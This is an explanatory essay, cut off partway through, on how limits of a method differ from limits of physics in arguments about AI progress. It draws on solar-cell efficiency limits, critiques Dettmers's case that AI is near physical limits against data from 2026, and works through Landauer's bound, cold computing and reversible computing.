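# Limits of a paradigm and limits of physics in arguments about how far AI can go

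## What is the difference between the limit of a method and a limit of physics?

Many forecasters who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to stop improving soon point to limits they think it will reach. They argue that the neural networks behind today's systems may have flaws that greater size will not fix, that chips already have parts only a few atoms thick, and that people have written a limited amount of text to train on. Even if all of this is true, AI might keep improving, because a limit on one way of building it may not apply to another.

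A paradigm here is a family of methods that share a basic design. Its paradigm ceiling is the best performance those methods can reach without changing that design. A physical limit follows from the laws of physics and holds for every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Headroom is the distance between present performance and a limit, so a figure for headroom means little unless the writer says which limit.

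Every stated limit is the conclusion of an argument. Some of the premises are laws of nature, and others are design choices that could be changed. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini imagines people trying to reach the moon with ever taller towers and then with a hot-air balloon, which climbs much higher but still can't get there because it needs air to float and the air runs out. The balloon's limit follows from both physics and the decision to float. A rocket obeys the same physics but doesn't need to float, so it doesn't have that limit.

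### A worked example: the solar cell

A solar cell is made of a semiconductor, a material in which an electron needs a fixed minimum energy, called the band gap, to break loose and carry current. An ordinary solar cell has one junction, a boundary between two layers of the material where the freed charges separate. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of such a cell.

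Most of the loss comes from having a single band gap. Light particles (photons) with less energy than the gap free no electrons, and in silicon they carry about 19% of the energy in sunlight. A photon with more energy than the gap still frees only one electron, and the surplus turns into heat, which in silicon accounts for about another 33%. A wider gap loses less energy as heat but leaves more light unused, so efficiency is highest at an intermediate gap. Anything that absorbs light must also emit it, so more energy is lost when some freed electrons fall back and emit photons. Shockley and Queisser calculated a maximum efficiency of 30%. Later calculations with the measured spectrum of sunlight raised the figure to between 33% and 34%.

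Nobody has exceeded that limit with the kind of cell it applies to. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) lists a gallium arsenide cell from 2018 as the best one-junction cell in ordinary sunlight, at 29.1%. Silicon cells had reached 28.1% by June 2026, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026).

Physics requires a solar cell to emit some light, but using a single junction is a design choice. Engineers can stack several junctions, with a wide band gap on top to absorb the energetic blue light and narrower gaps underneath to absorb what passes through. Green and colleagues list a three-junction cell with an efficiency of 39.5% in ordinary sunlight, well above the Shockley-Queisser limit. In July, the Chinese manufacturer LONGi (2026) reported 35.5% for a cheaper stack, a layer of perovskite crystal on silicon, and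 put the maximum for that pairing at 43%.

The 33% limit also assumes that sunlight arrives at its natural strength, and lenses remove that assumption. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, measured 47.6% for a four-junction cell under light 665 times stronger than ordinary sunlight. People often compare this record with the 33% limit, but the comparison in ordinary sunlight is fairer, because measurements under concentrated light conventionally leave out the diffuse part of sunlight. Green and colleagues advise multiplying by 0.8746 to get the thermodynamic efficiency. That gives about 41.6%, only just above the limit for a one-junction cell under the strongest possible concentration.

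| What the designer allows | Ceiling | Best measured cell |
|---|---|---|
| One junction, ordinary sunlight | about 33.7% | 29.1% |
| Perovskite on silicon, ordinary sunlight | about 43% | 35.5% |
| Any number of junctions, ordinary sunlight | about 68.7% | 39.5% |
| One junction, fully concentrated sunlight | 40.7% | 30.8% (at 61 suns) |
| Any number of junctions, fully concentrated sunlight | 86.8% | 47.6% (at 665 suns, before the correction) |
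| Any device at all | 93.3% | – |

The step from 86.8% to 93.3% is instructive, because 86.8% looks like a law of nature. It allows infinitely many junctions and perfect materials. But as Buddhiraju, Santhanam and Fan (2017), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation*, explain, it holds only for reciprocal systems, in which light can travel any path in both directions. A hot absorber in such a system shines part of its energy straight back at the sun. An optical device called a circulator can send that glow to a second, cooler absorber instead, where an engine extracts more work from it, and the glow of the second absorber can go to a third. With infinitely many stages the efficiency reaches 93.3%, which physicists call the Landsberg limit:

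η = 1 − (4/3)(Tₐ/Tₛ) + (1/3)(Tₐ/Tₛ)⁴

Here Tₛ is the temperature of the sun, about 6,000 kelvin, and Tₐ is the temperature of the surroundings, about 300 kelvin. These are the only variables in the formula, so raising the limit would require a hotter sun or colder surroundings, not a better junction, mirror or material. Raizen, Barr and Helal (2026), in *Photonic Maxwell's demon as an energy resource*, describe the lower limits, including 86.8%, as "properties of particular thermodynamic architectures".

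To tell the two kinds of limit apart, one can remove from the derivation each premise that a designer could have chosen differently, then check whether the remaining premises still give the same number.

### Loose limits and tight ones

A limit that survives that procedure is not necessarily useful. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), a survey of the known limits on computing published in *Nature*, Igor Markov, a computer engineer at the University of Michigan, asks how closely real machines can approach each one. A tight limit is close enough to what engineers can achieve to constrain them, while a loose one is too far away to affect anything they build.

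Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, shows how loose a physical limit can be. Two calculations from basic physics allowed the doubling to continue for up to 150 and 600 years. The chip industry's consensus at the time was that it would last 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons. Both physical limits may be correct, but they were too distant to help anyone plan a chip factory.

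Markov writes that "reasonably tight limits are rare" and singles out one on parallel computing. Processors take up space and signals between them travel at a finite speed, so adding processors eventually stops helping. A calculation that takes T steps one after another still needs at least about the cube root of T steps with any number of processors on a flat surface, and about the fourth root in a solid block. For a million steps, those minimums are roughly 100 and 32, ignoring constant factors. This limit matters in practice because communication already causes most of the delay in real chips.

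Other limits look tight until someone examines their assumptions. Chipmakers print circuits with light, which cannot be focused to a spot much smaller than its wavelength. By this limit, a 193-nanometre laser with the best lenses could print features no smaller than about 69 nanometres. Yet the industry used those lasers for its 45-nanometre generation of chips and kept using them down to 14. Diffraction still blurred the light, but engineers had dropped the assumption that the mask, the stencil through which the light shines, should resemble the intended circuit. They used software to distort the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Markov concludes that for an engineer who runs into a limit, "understanding its assumptions is a key to circumventing it".

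Some limits are unproven. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have answers a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Much experience supports this belief, but nobody has derived it from anything more basic. Conjectures like this are common in arguments about AI.

### Three ceilings that people cite for AI

The current debate is mostly about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers measure training computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to past training runs to relate a model's error to the computation, the data and the number of adjustable parameters. It describes the family of models they measured. Effective compute is the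 physical computation multiplied by the gain from better software. If a laboratory uses ten times as many FLOP and finds a method that needs a tenth as many for the same result, its effective compute grows a hundredfold, or by two OOMs.

The first of the three ceilings is that of the transformer, the 2017 network architecture behind today's language models. Critics have proposed many things that they say no transformer could ever do. One argument is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each piece of text it produces and can't solve a problem that needs more. This assumes that the model must answer at once. Carlini points out that a model can write out its intermediate reasoning before it answers, and each piece of text it writes brings another pass through the layers.

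Chips also face a limit of method, because nearly all of them use CMOS, a transistor technology whose parts cannot shrink much below the size of a few atoms. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that chips could become about 2 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient within the current paradigm, and about 6 before reaching Landauer's bound, the least heat that physics allows when a computer erases a bit. The two estimates differ by a factor of about ten thousand only because they use different limits.

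The supply of text is another proposed limit. Most of what language models have learned comes from human writing, which is finite in supply, and developers have used more of it with each generation of models. This argument assumes that a model must learn from human writing.

The evidence for these ceilings varies in strength. The silicon ceiling is based on the measured behaviour of transistors, and the text ceiling on a count of what people have written. The ceiling for transformers is mostly conjecture, and past conjectures about it have often been wrong. Carlini recalls being fairly certain, around 2021, that a network trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks sceptics to commit in advance to a specific result that would change their minds. He still expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth, but admits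 that he has no idea what.

### The missing step

The argument from a paradigm ceiling to the end of AI progress usually runs like this:

1. Recent progress in AI comes from a particular paradigm.
2. That paradigm has a ceiling.
3. Present systems are close to the ceiling.
4. Therefore AI will soon stop improving.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises are about one way of building AI and the conclusion is about AI in general. The argument also needs the premise that no successor able to pass the ceiling will arrive in the period that matters. People seldom state this premise, perhaps because it sounds much harder to defend when stated. Evidence about transformers, transistors or text cannot establish it, since it is a claim about what researchers will find next. The successor also need not be wholly new. Stacked solar cells, for example, still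 use semiconductor junctions, but they use more than one.

The missing premise may well be true, particularly over short periods, because a successor changes little until it leaves the laboratory. In 2013 researchers had a five-junction solar cell with 38.8% efficiency. Someone who predicted that year that ordinary rooftop panels would stay below 33% for another decade would have been right, because the panels people bought still used a single silicon junction. The best full-size silicon module in pv magazine's 2026 summary is 26.4% efficient. A forecaster who gives some reason to think that successors will take more than two years to arrive and spread can therefore rely on a paradigm's limit to predict AI over the next two years, but not over the next thirty.

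An argument from a physical limit doesn't need the further premise, because every successor must obey the same laws. If AI were close to such a limit, no invention would help. The argument then depends entirely on whether present systems are that close, which is a question of measurement.

### The opposite mistake

Optimists sometimes make an error with the same structure. They argue that progress will be fast because physics permits computers and learning methods vastly better than ours. This argument also leaves out a premise about methods, namely that ways of achieving these improvements exist and that people or machines will find and build them quickly. Distance from a physical limit measures how much improvement is possible, but not how long it will take.

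Technology can improve slowly even when it is far from its physical limit. Stacked solar cells in ordinary sunlight have a theoretical efficiency limit near 69%, but the leading results in the tables that Green and colleagues maintain are 38.8% from 2013, 39.2% from 2018 and 39.5% from 2021. The gain over those eight years is less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the measurement error on some of the cells. In computing, the industry roadmap once forecast 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but actual processors ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Markov says the forecasters counted on solutions nobody had developed yet and overlooked limits much nearer than the fundamental ones.

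A large distance to the physical limits has some value as evidence, because it removes one reason to expect progress to stop and leaves room for a very fast advance if other conditions allow it. Forethought, which estimates the total headroom at dozens of orders of magnitude, treats its estimates this way and warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does. A loss of funding can also end progress before physics does. The moon landings ended in 1972 after the United States cut the space programme's share of its budget.

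## Does the case that AI is already near its physical limits hold up?

The fullest recent case that AI is already close to the limits of physics is Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, works on running large models with less memory. He thinks there will never be artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can do everything people can, including physical work. He also calls superintelligence, an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability, a fantasy. But he does see value in current AI, and a month later, in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* (2026), he urged readers to practise working with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

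His case has five main premises:

1. Moving data costs more than computing with it, and the gap widens as transistors shrink.
2. The transformer is already "close to physically optimal".
3. GPUs, the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then they have gained only features that designers can add once.
4. Linear progress needs exponential resources.
5. Scaling, the practice of training ever larger models with ever more computation, has one or two years left.

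Dettmers presents all of this as following from the fact that computation is physical, but only the premise about moving data gets much support from physics.

### Where the physics stops

To compute anything useful, Dettmers writes, a machine must bring information from far away to one place and combine it. Smaller transistors make combining it much more efficient but help less with moving it. The resources needed to move it, he says, grow with the square of the distance. A chip's caches, which store data near the processor, illustrate this. All three levels of cache use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are farther away. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10 exaflops (ten billion billion operations a second), he says, but no memory could supply data fast enough to make that speed useful.

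As with Markov's limit on parallel computing, a law of nature is behind this. Signals take time to travel, so distance causes some delay in every machine. The length of the delay depends on the design, and present chips keep most of their memory apart from the circuits that do the arithmetic. A reader who commented on Dettmers's essay asked why it leaves out memristors, components that store a number as an electrical resistance and can do arithmetic where the number is stored. The reader thinks they promise to be orders of magnitude more efficient. Even if they disappoint, an argument from physics has to cover them, and the essay's argument covers only conventional chips.

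Dettmers then extends the reasoning to the transformer. Some of its layers process each piece of text separately, while others, called attention, pool information from the rest of the text. He considers these the simplest ways to do the local and long-distance parts of the work, and concludes that better designs could add little. Showing that a design is near a physical optimum requires knowing the least energy or time that any design would need and how much the present one uses. Shockley and Queisser could make that comparison for the solar cell. Dettmers gives neither number for the transformer, so his claim is an engineer's judgement, though it may be a good one about how well the transformer suits a GPU. He does not consider that a network that used the chip less efficiently could still perform better if it learned more from each example. Dettmers himself warns the big laboratories that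 a small company might build the best model by innovating "beyond scale".

The argument is weakest where it moves from biology to machines. Dettmers argues that an animal can have only as many neurons as its diet can feed, and that humans raised this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to digest. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains. He writes that if human brains were bigger, her gut could not absorb enough food to keep both alive, so human intelligence has reached a physical boundary. He moves directly from this to the claim that "we are close to reaching the same limits for digital computation."

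Dettmers cites no source for the biology, but if it is right, the brain is limited by the capacity of the gut and the need to grow a second brain inside the body. Neither limit applies to a data centre. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. A commenter under the essay puts the brain's power at 40 watts, and at that rate a gigawatt would run 25 million brains. This comparison counts against Dettmers, because a brain that runs on so little power suggests that physics allows far more efficient computing than GPUs achieve.

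The premise about GPUs concerns engineering, which Dettmers knows first-hand. He says designers have sped up chips with a series of additions, such as faster memory and circuits that multiply whole tables of numbers at once. Several of these let chips store each number in fewer bits, first 16, then 8, then 4. Halving the bits lets a chip move and multiply roughly twice as many numbers, but with repeated halving the numbers soon become too coarse to use. Dettmers has studied which formats work best, and he expects any further change to trade memory against speed. He makes a good case that this source of improvement is nearly used up. He also names some that remain, including better memory, packaging and links between the chips in a rack, and expects the links to stop improving in 2026 or 2027. Whether there are others depends on future inventions.

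Dettmers supports the rule that linear progress needs exponential resources mostly by analogy. Particle physicists build ever more expensive experiments and mainly rule theories out. New ideas in a mature field overlap with old ones, so most of them are refinements. For language models there is more direct evidence, because scaling laws behave roughly like this. In simplified form, with P for performance and C for computation:

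P = a + b log₁₀ C

Every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, b, to P. The formula sets no ceiling on P, which rises as long as C does. The value of b depends on the method, so a better method can raise it.

The forecast that scaling will end in a year or two therefore needs another argument. Dettmers says that better GPUs used to offset the growing demand for computation, so companies got linear gains at roughly linear cost. He argues that GPUs have now stopped improving, so the cost will grow exponentially and further gains will soon be "physically infeasible". But at that point, a shortage of money, factories or power stations would stop companies. Those are serious constraints, but they depend on what people choose to build and pay for.

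### The reply that chips have room to spare

Within a week Dan Fu, a computer scientist who leads the team writing low-level chip software at Together AI, answered with an essay. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. Recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do. During inference, when a finished model answers users, the share is often below 10%. Models also lagged behind the hardware, because developers had trained the ones then in use on older chips, and the largest clusters of new chips had barely begun to contribute.

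The 20% is not a physical limit either, since Meta's technical report on Llama 3, an earlier model, gives 38–43%, as quoted by the blogger rosikand. Going from 20% to 100% would yield five times as much computation from the same chips, and starting from Llama 3's level would yield about two and a half times as much. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to build leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so going from 20% to 100% would equal about one year of growth.

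The low figure for inference partly reflects Dettmers's own point. A model writes one piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip must fetch a lot of data from memory, so its arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time. *Model FLOPs utilization*, a glossary entry by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes low use of these circuits as natural at this stage and recommends measuring how much of the memory bandwidth a system uses. Better software can still increase output a lot. SemiAnalysis reports that the output of an AMD chip running DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose 110-fold in 26 days. But such jumps tend to come just after a model's release, when the software that runs it is still crude, so they don't show how much the best software can improve.

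Fu also counts on training with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA, which sells the chips for it, reports that its 4-bit method can match the accuracy of training with 8 or 16 bits. Dettmers also lists 4-bit training, as the last of the one-off features. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects much more from improvements of this general kind. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing models, software and chips together can turn many twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take nearly seven doublings.

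All these replies are arguments that the present paradigm has more room. They dispute how close AI is to the ceiling, but not the assumption that it must stop there. If engineers used up all the room Fu describes, his reply would give no reason to expect further progress. Dettmers would still have no reason to expect progress to stop, since he has not shown that other kinds of chip and model would hit the same ceiling. The two did discuss successors to the paradigm in their January debate, the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Its listed topics include state-space models, an alternative to the transformer that was already appearing in working systems. In his essay, Dettmers had expected very little from them because he thought they tackled the same problem as attention.

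### When a forecaster can cite a law

Physical laws explain why the towers and balloons that Carlini imagined cannot reach the moon, but he points out that no such law is known to limit language models. He also gives the example of early computers, which ran on vacuum tubes. Physics rules out packing a million tubes into a square inch. That limit was real for tubes, but engineers replaced them with transistors. Dettmers can cite a physical law to show that moving data farther takes more resources, but his arguments about the transformer, the price of GPUs and the pace of research rest only on what people have managed so far.

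It doesn't follow that progress will continue, and Carlini is unsure who has the burden of proof. Someone who claims that a machine can do everything better than a human ought to show that it is possible. But once a trend has held over six orders of magnitude, perhaps someone who predicts that it will fail over the next three should explain why. When he wrote in March 2025, OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, an expensive model that he found only slightly better than GPT-4. He thought later models might follow the same pattern, but he could not name a law that required it.

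The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* relies on a longer list of limits. Its author, who has a PhD in computational neuroscience, begins with bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. The author argues that AI faces five such limits: computing power, algorithms, data, the slow pace of experiments and the unpredictability of the world. Since any one of these is enough to stop exponential growth, the author argues, anyone who expects such growth must believe that none of the five will prevent it.

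A single limit is enough to end exponential growth eventually. But the author grants that what matters is when growth levels off, and puts this at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". None of the five limits yields that estimate. On computing power, the essay cites a former head of Intel, who said in 2015 that transistor counts were doubling about every two and a half years instead of every two, which is still exponential growth. On algorithms, it points to sorting programs, where the largest gain came between 1956 and 1959 and later ones were small. But sorting by comparing items has a proven minimum number of steps, and the 1959 method already came close to it in typical cases. The essay offers no such minimum for learning. On unpredictability, it argues that even a mind a thousand times smarter than ours could not forecast the weather far ahead. This may well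 be true, but it doesn't limit how well an AI could design chips.

One commenter objected that scaling laws describe a specific algorithm and cannot show what other algorithms will do. The commenter also noted that a human brain, unlike an AI, has to fit through the birth canal. In reply to another reader, the author agreed that the section on algorithms was the weakest, and added that there must be huge efficiency gains somewhere because the brain runs on 12 watts.

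### The forecasts against the record of 2026

Dettmers attached dates to several of his claims, so they can be checked. Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over. The switch to fewer bits per operation cannot explain this growth, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the width gets the same score. NVIDIA's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

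GPUs, then, did not reach their best performance per cost around 2018. Dettmers could answer that these figures are peak speeds from specification sheets, which memory cannot keep up with. Epoch AI has another measurement that is closer to the work chips deliver. Its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' peak computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak capacity was therefore yielding about three-quarters more work than a year earlier. If slow memory had kept chips from using their added speed, that yield should have fallen. The gain is also hard to reconcile with Dettmers's view that engineers have largely solved efficient inference.

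His deadline for the end of scaling, two years after his essay, is December 2027 and has not yet arrived. In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that training computation was growing fivefold a year, although this is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent slowdown. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. So far, the leading companies have taken a growing share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

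Training costs do not fit Dettmers's history. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, so better chips have offset only a small part of the growth in computation. Companies' costs were rising exponentially before he wrote, and they have continued to. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), though that growth can't continue indefinitely.

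Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, after which models would no longer improve in ways that matter. That plateau did not arrive in 2026, as results on the Remote Labor Index show. The index is a good test because it gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. On its page for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for the model. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

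This rise is compatible with the rule about linear progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the computation used to train them has grown exponentially. But the Remote Labor Index counts a project only if the work matches a professional's, so a steady improvement in quality can bring many projects up to that standard within a year, which means very fast progress on the scale an employer cares about. The amount of progress that accompanies a given increase in computation has also changed. Older kinds of models gained 6 points a year, and the 14-point trend began with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

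If scaling no longer brought worthwhile gains, one would also expect companies with less hardware to catch up, as Dettmers thought they might. Most of the rivals he had in mind release models that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that such open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. More computation may not be the only reason for the lead, since the big laboratories also have more researchers and keep their methods secret.

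These results count against the claims about GPUs and an early plateau, but they do not measure how far the transformer is from a physical optimum, since models could have improved this quickly while approaching that optimum. The scores also do not separate gains due to scale from gains due to better training methods.

They also don't show whether AI will ever meet Dettmers's definition of AGI, because the Remote Labor Index covers only work that people can do on a computer. He expects slow progress on physical work because robots need real-world data, which is expensive to collect. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with simulated robots, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Simulated data is cheap, so this result doesn't show whether he is right about robots in the real world.

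## What is the least energy that physics allows a computation to use?

Dettmers gave no figure for the least energy a transformer's work requires, but Rolf Landauer of IBM gave one in 1961 for a single small step in computing, erasing a bit. He argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, whatever the memory is made of.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A one-bit memory is an object with two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1. Erasing it means setting it to a fixed value, say 1, regardless of what it held before. Landauer's argument rests on the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy never falls. A system that is equally likely to be in any of W states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The argument then takes four steps:

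1. Before the erasure, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Afterwards it is certainly 1, so its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T of entropy when they absorb an amount of heat Q. To gain k ln 2, they must absorb at least:

Q = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

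The heat is so small that nobody managed to test this directly for half a century, and several physicists and philosophers doubted the principle. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) reported the first direct test in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*. Their memory was a glass bead in water, two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A laser that flicked rapidly between two points created two neighbouring traps, and the trap that held the bead stood for 0 or 1. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the traps, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards the right-hand trap, and then raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera and calculated the heat from its path and the force on it.

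Fast erasures released several times Landauer's minimum. When the researchers slowed the process to tens of seconds, the average heat levelled off at the minimum. For slow erasures, doubling the time roughly halved the heat released above the minimum. Single runs sometimes released less than the minimum, because random kicks from water molecules can help push the bead across, but the average over hundreds of runs did not. The test was imperfect because at most about 95% of the erasures succeeded, and the theoretical minimum at that success rate is about 30% lower than for perfect erasure.

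### From bits to AI chips

Forethought's research note turns Landauer's bound into a limit for AI chips. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them, or 16 bits, and gives out one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought allows a little extra for intermediate steps and assumes 10 erasures per FLOP:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

It puts the chips of March 2025 at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The limit is 3 million times higher, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

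The figure for present chips is about right. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) uses NVIDIA's H100 as an example. That chip does at most 3.96 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 5.7 × 10¹² per joule. Using that figure instead would add only about 0.2 orders of magnitude to the headroom. Two other assumptions matter much more.

One is that a bit needs only kT ln 2 of energy. A bit has to stay where it is until the computer changes it, and heat constantly jostles it. The average wait before it flips by accident grows exponentially with the height of the barrier between its two states:

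waiting time = t₀ × exp(barrier height / kT)

For the bead, t₀ was about a second. A barrier of 8 kT kept it in place for about 3,000 seconds (50 minutes), which is too short to be useful in a chip with billions of transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. If a chip turns all of that energy into heat at every switch, this removes 1 to 2 OOMs of possible improvement in efficiency.

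The other assumption is that an operation requires only about 10 erasures. Real circuits take many small steps to get from input to output. Ho and colleagues count 368 transistors in a standard circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, and reduce this to 300 to allow for clever design. Only about a tenth of a circuit's transistors typically switch in each cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. But a processor also needs circuits to control the arithmetic, and the H100 seems to have about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would need. Ho and colleagues therefore use a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

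That range is for 4-bit numbers, but Forethought's estimate is for 8-bit numbers. A simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so the range for 8 bits is roughly 120 to 12,000 erasures. Replacing Forethought's 10 erasures with these figures removes 1.1 to 3.1 OOMs.

| Assumptions | Limit in FLOP per joule | Headroom over 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's: kT ln 2 per bit, 10 erasures | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 OOMs |
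| Reliable bits (10 to 100 times the energy) | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 to 5.5 OOMs |
| A real multiplier (120 to 12,000 switches) | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ to 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 to 5.4 OOMs |
| Both changes | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 to 4.4 OOMs |

With both changes, the remaining possible improvement is between 25-fold and 25,000-fold, instead of 3-million-fold. Ho and colleagues also account for the energy lost in wires and leakage current, and their central estimate is that CMOS chips could reach about 200 times their present efficiency.

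The lower figures are not physical limits, though. The number of switches depends on the circuit, and the energy needed for reliability depends on how the chip switches. For example, the barrier was more than 8 kT high whenever the bead had to hold its state, yet a slow erasure released only about 0.7 kT of heat because the researchers lowered the barrier gently before they moved the bead. A reliable bit needs a high barrier, but the energy in that barrier doesn't have to become heat each time the bit changes. Ho and colleagues state that their estimate leaves out chips designed to recover this energy.

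So Forethought's estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude is 2 to 5 orders of magnitude too high as a forecast of what ordinary chip design could reach. It may be too low as an estimate of what physics permits, because Landauer's bound depends on the temperature and on how much information the computation erases.

### Colder computers

Because the bound is proportional to temperature, erasing a bit at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, can in principle release about 71 times less heat than erasing one at 300 kelvin. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bit that works at this temperature. The bit is a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film, that can rest in either of two neighbouring spots. The researchers pushed vortices back and forth with an alternating current and measured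 the work. In the best case, each cycle took about four times Landauer's bound at that temperature, or roughly an eighteenth of the bound at room temperature. Their equipment could not carry out a full erasure, which is a different operation from moving a bit back and forth, but their numerical analysis suggests that an erasure would take less than ten times the bound.

A refrigerator has to keep such a memory cold, however. To remove heat Q from something at temperature T꜀ and release it into a room at temperature Tₕ, even a perfect refrigerator needs Q(Tₕ/T꜀ − 1) of work. The total energy is then Q × Tₕ/T꜀. If Q is the minimum for one erasure, kT꜀ ln 2, the total is:

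kT꜀ ln 2 × Tₕ/T꜀ = kTₕ ln 2

This is exactly the bound for the warm room, so the refrigerator uses up the entire saving, and real refrigerators use even more energy. Amir (2026) makes the practical point in TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that cooling considerably shrinks the vortex memory's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Cold chips may still be worth building if the cold makes them work better in other ways. But cooling can lower total energy use below the room-temperature bound only if the surroundings are cold too.

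### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only when a computer loses information. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 if both its inputs are 1 and gives 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so a 0 doesn't show which pair produced it, and the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to work out the input from the output. If a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps the 3 along with the 8, it can recover the 5.

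A long calculation that never erased anything would accumulate intermediate results, and clearing them away would mean erasing them. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. As Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* explains, his computer runs forward to the answer, copies it into blank memory, which erases nothing, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, returning everything except the copy to its starting state. A calculation with a billion steps and a one-page answer therefore has no minimum energy for the steps, only for eventually erasing the page. However, the computer does roughly twice the work and needs memory for all the intermediate results in the meantime. Because the energy saved may not outweigh these overheads, *RENESIS* (2026), a design tool for such circuits, compares the two for each circuit.

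Keeping the information removes the theoretical minimum, but a chip also has to avoid wasting energy when it switches. An ordinary gate stores charge on a wire by connecting it abruptly to the full supply voltage V. If the wire has capacitance C, this turns ½CV² of energy into heat, and the chip later discards the energy on the wire as well. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually, so that there is never much voltage across the switch, and afterwards let the charge flow back to the supply. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the loss when the voltage rises over a time t, much longer than RC, through a switch of resistance R:

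loss = (2RC/t) × ½CV²

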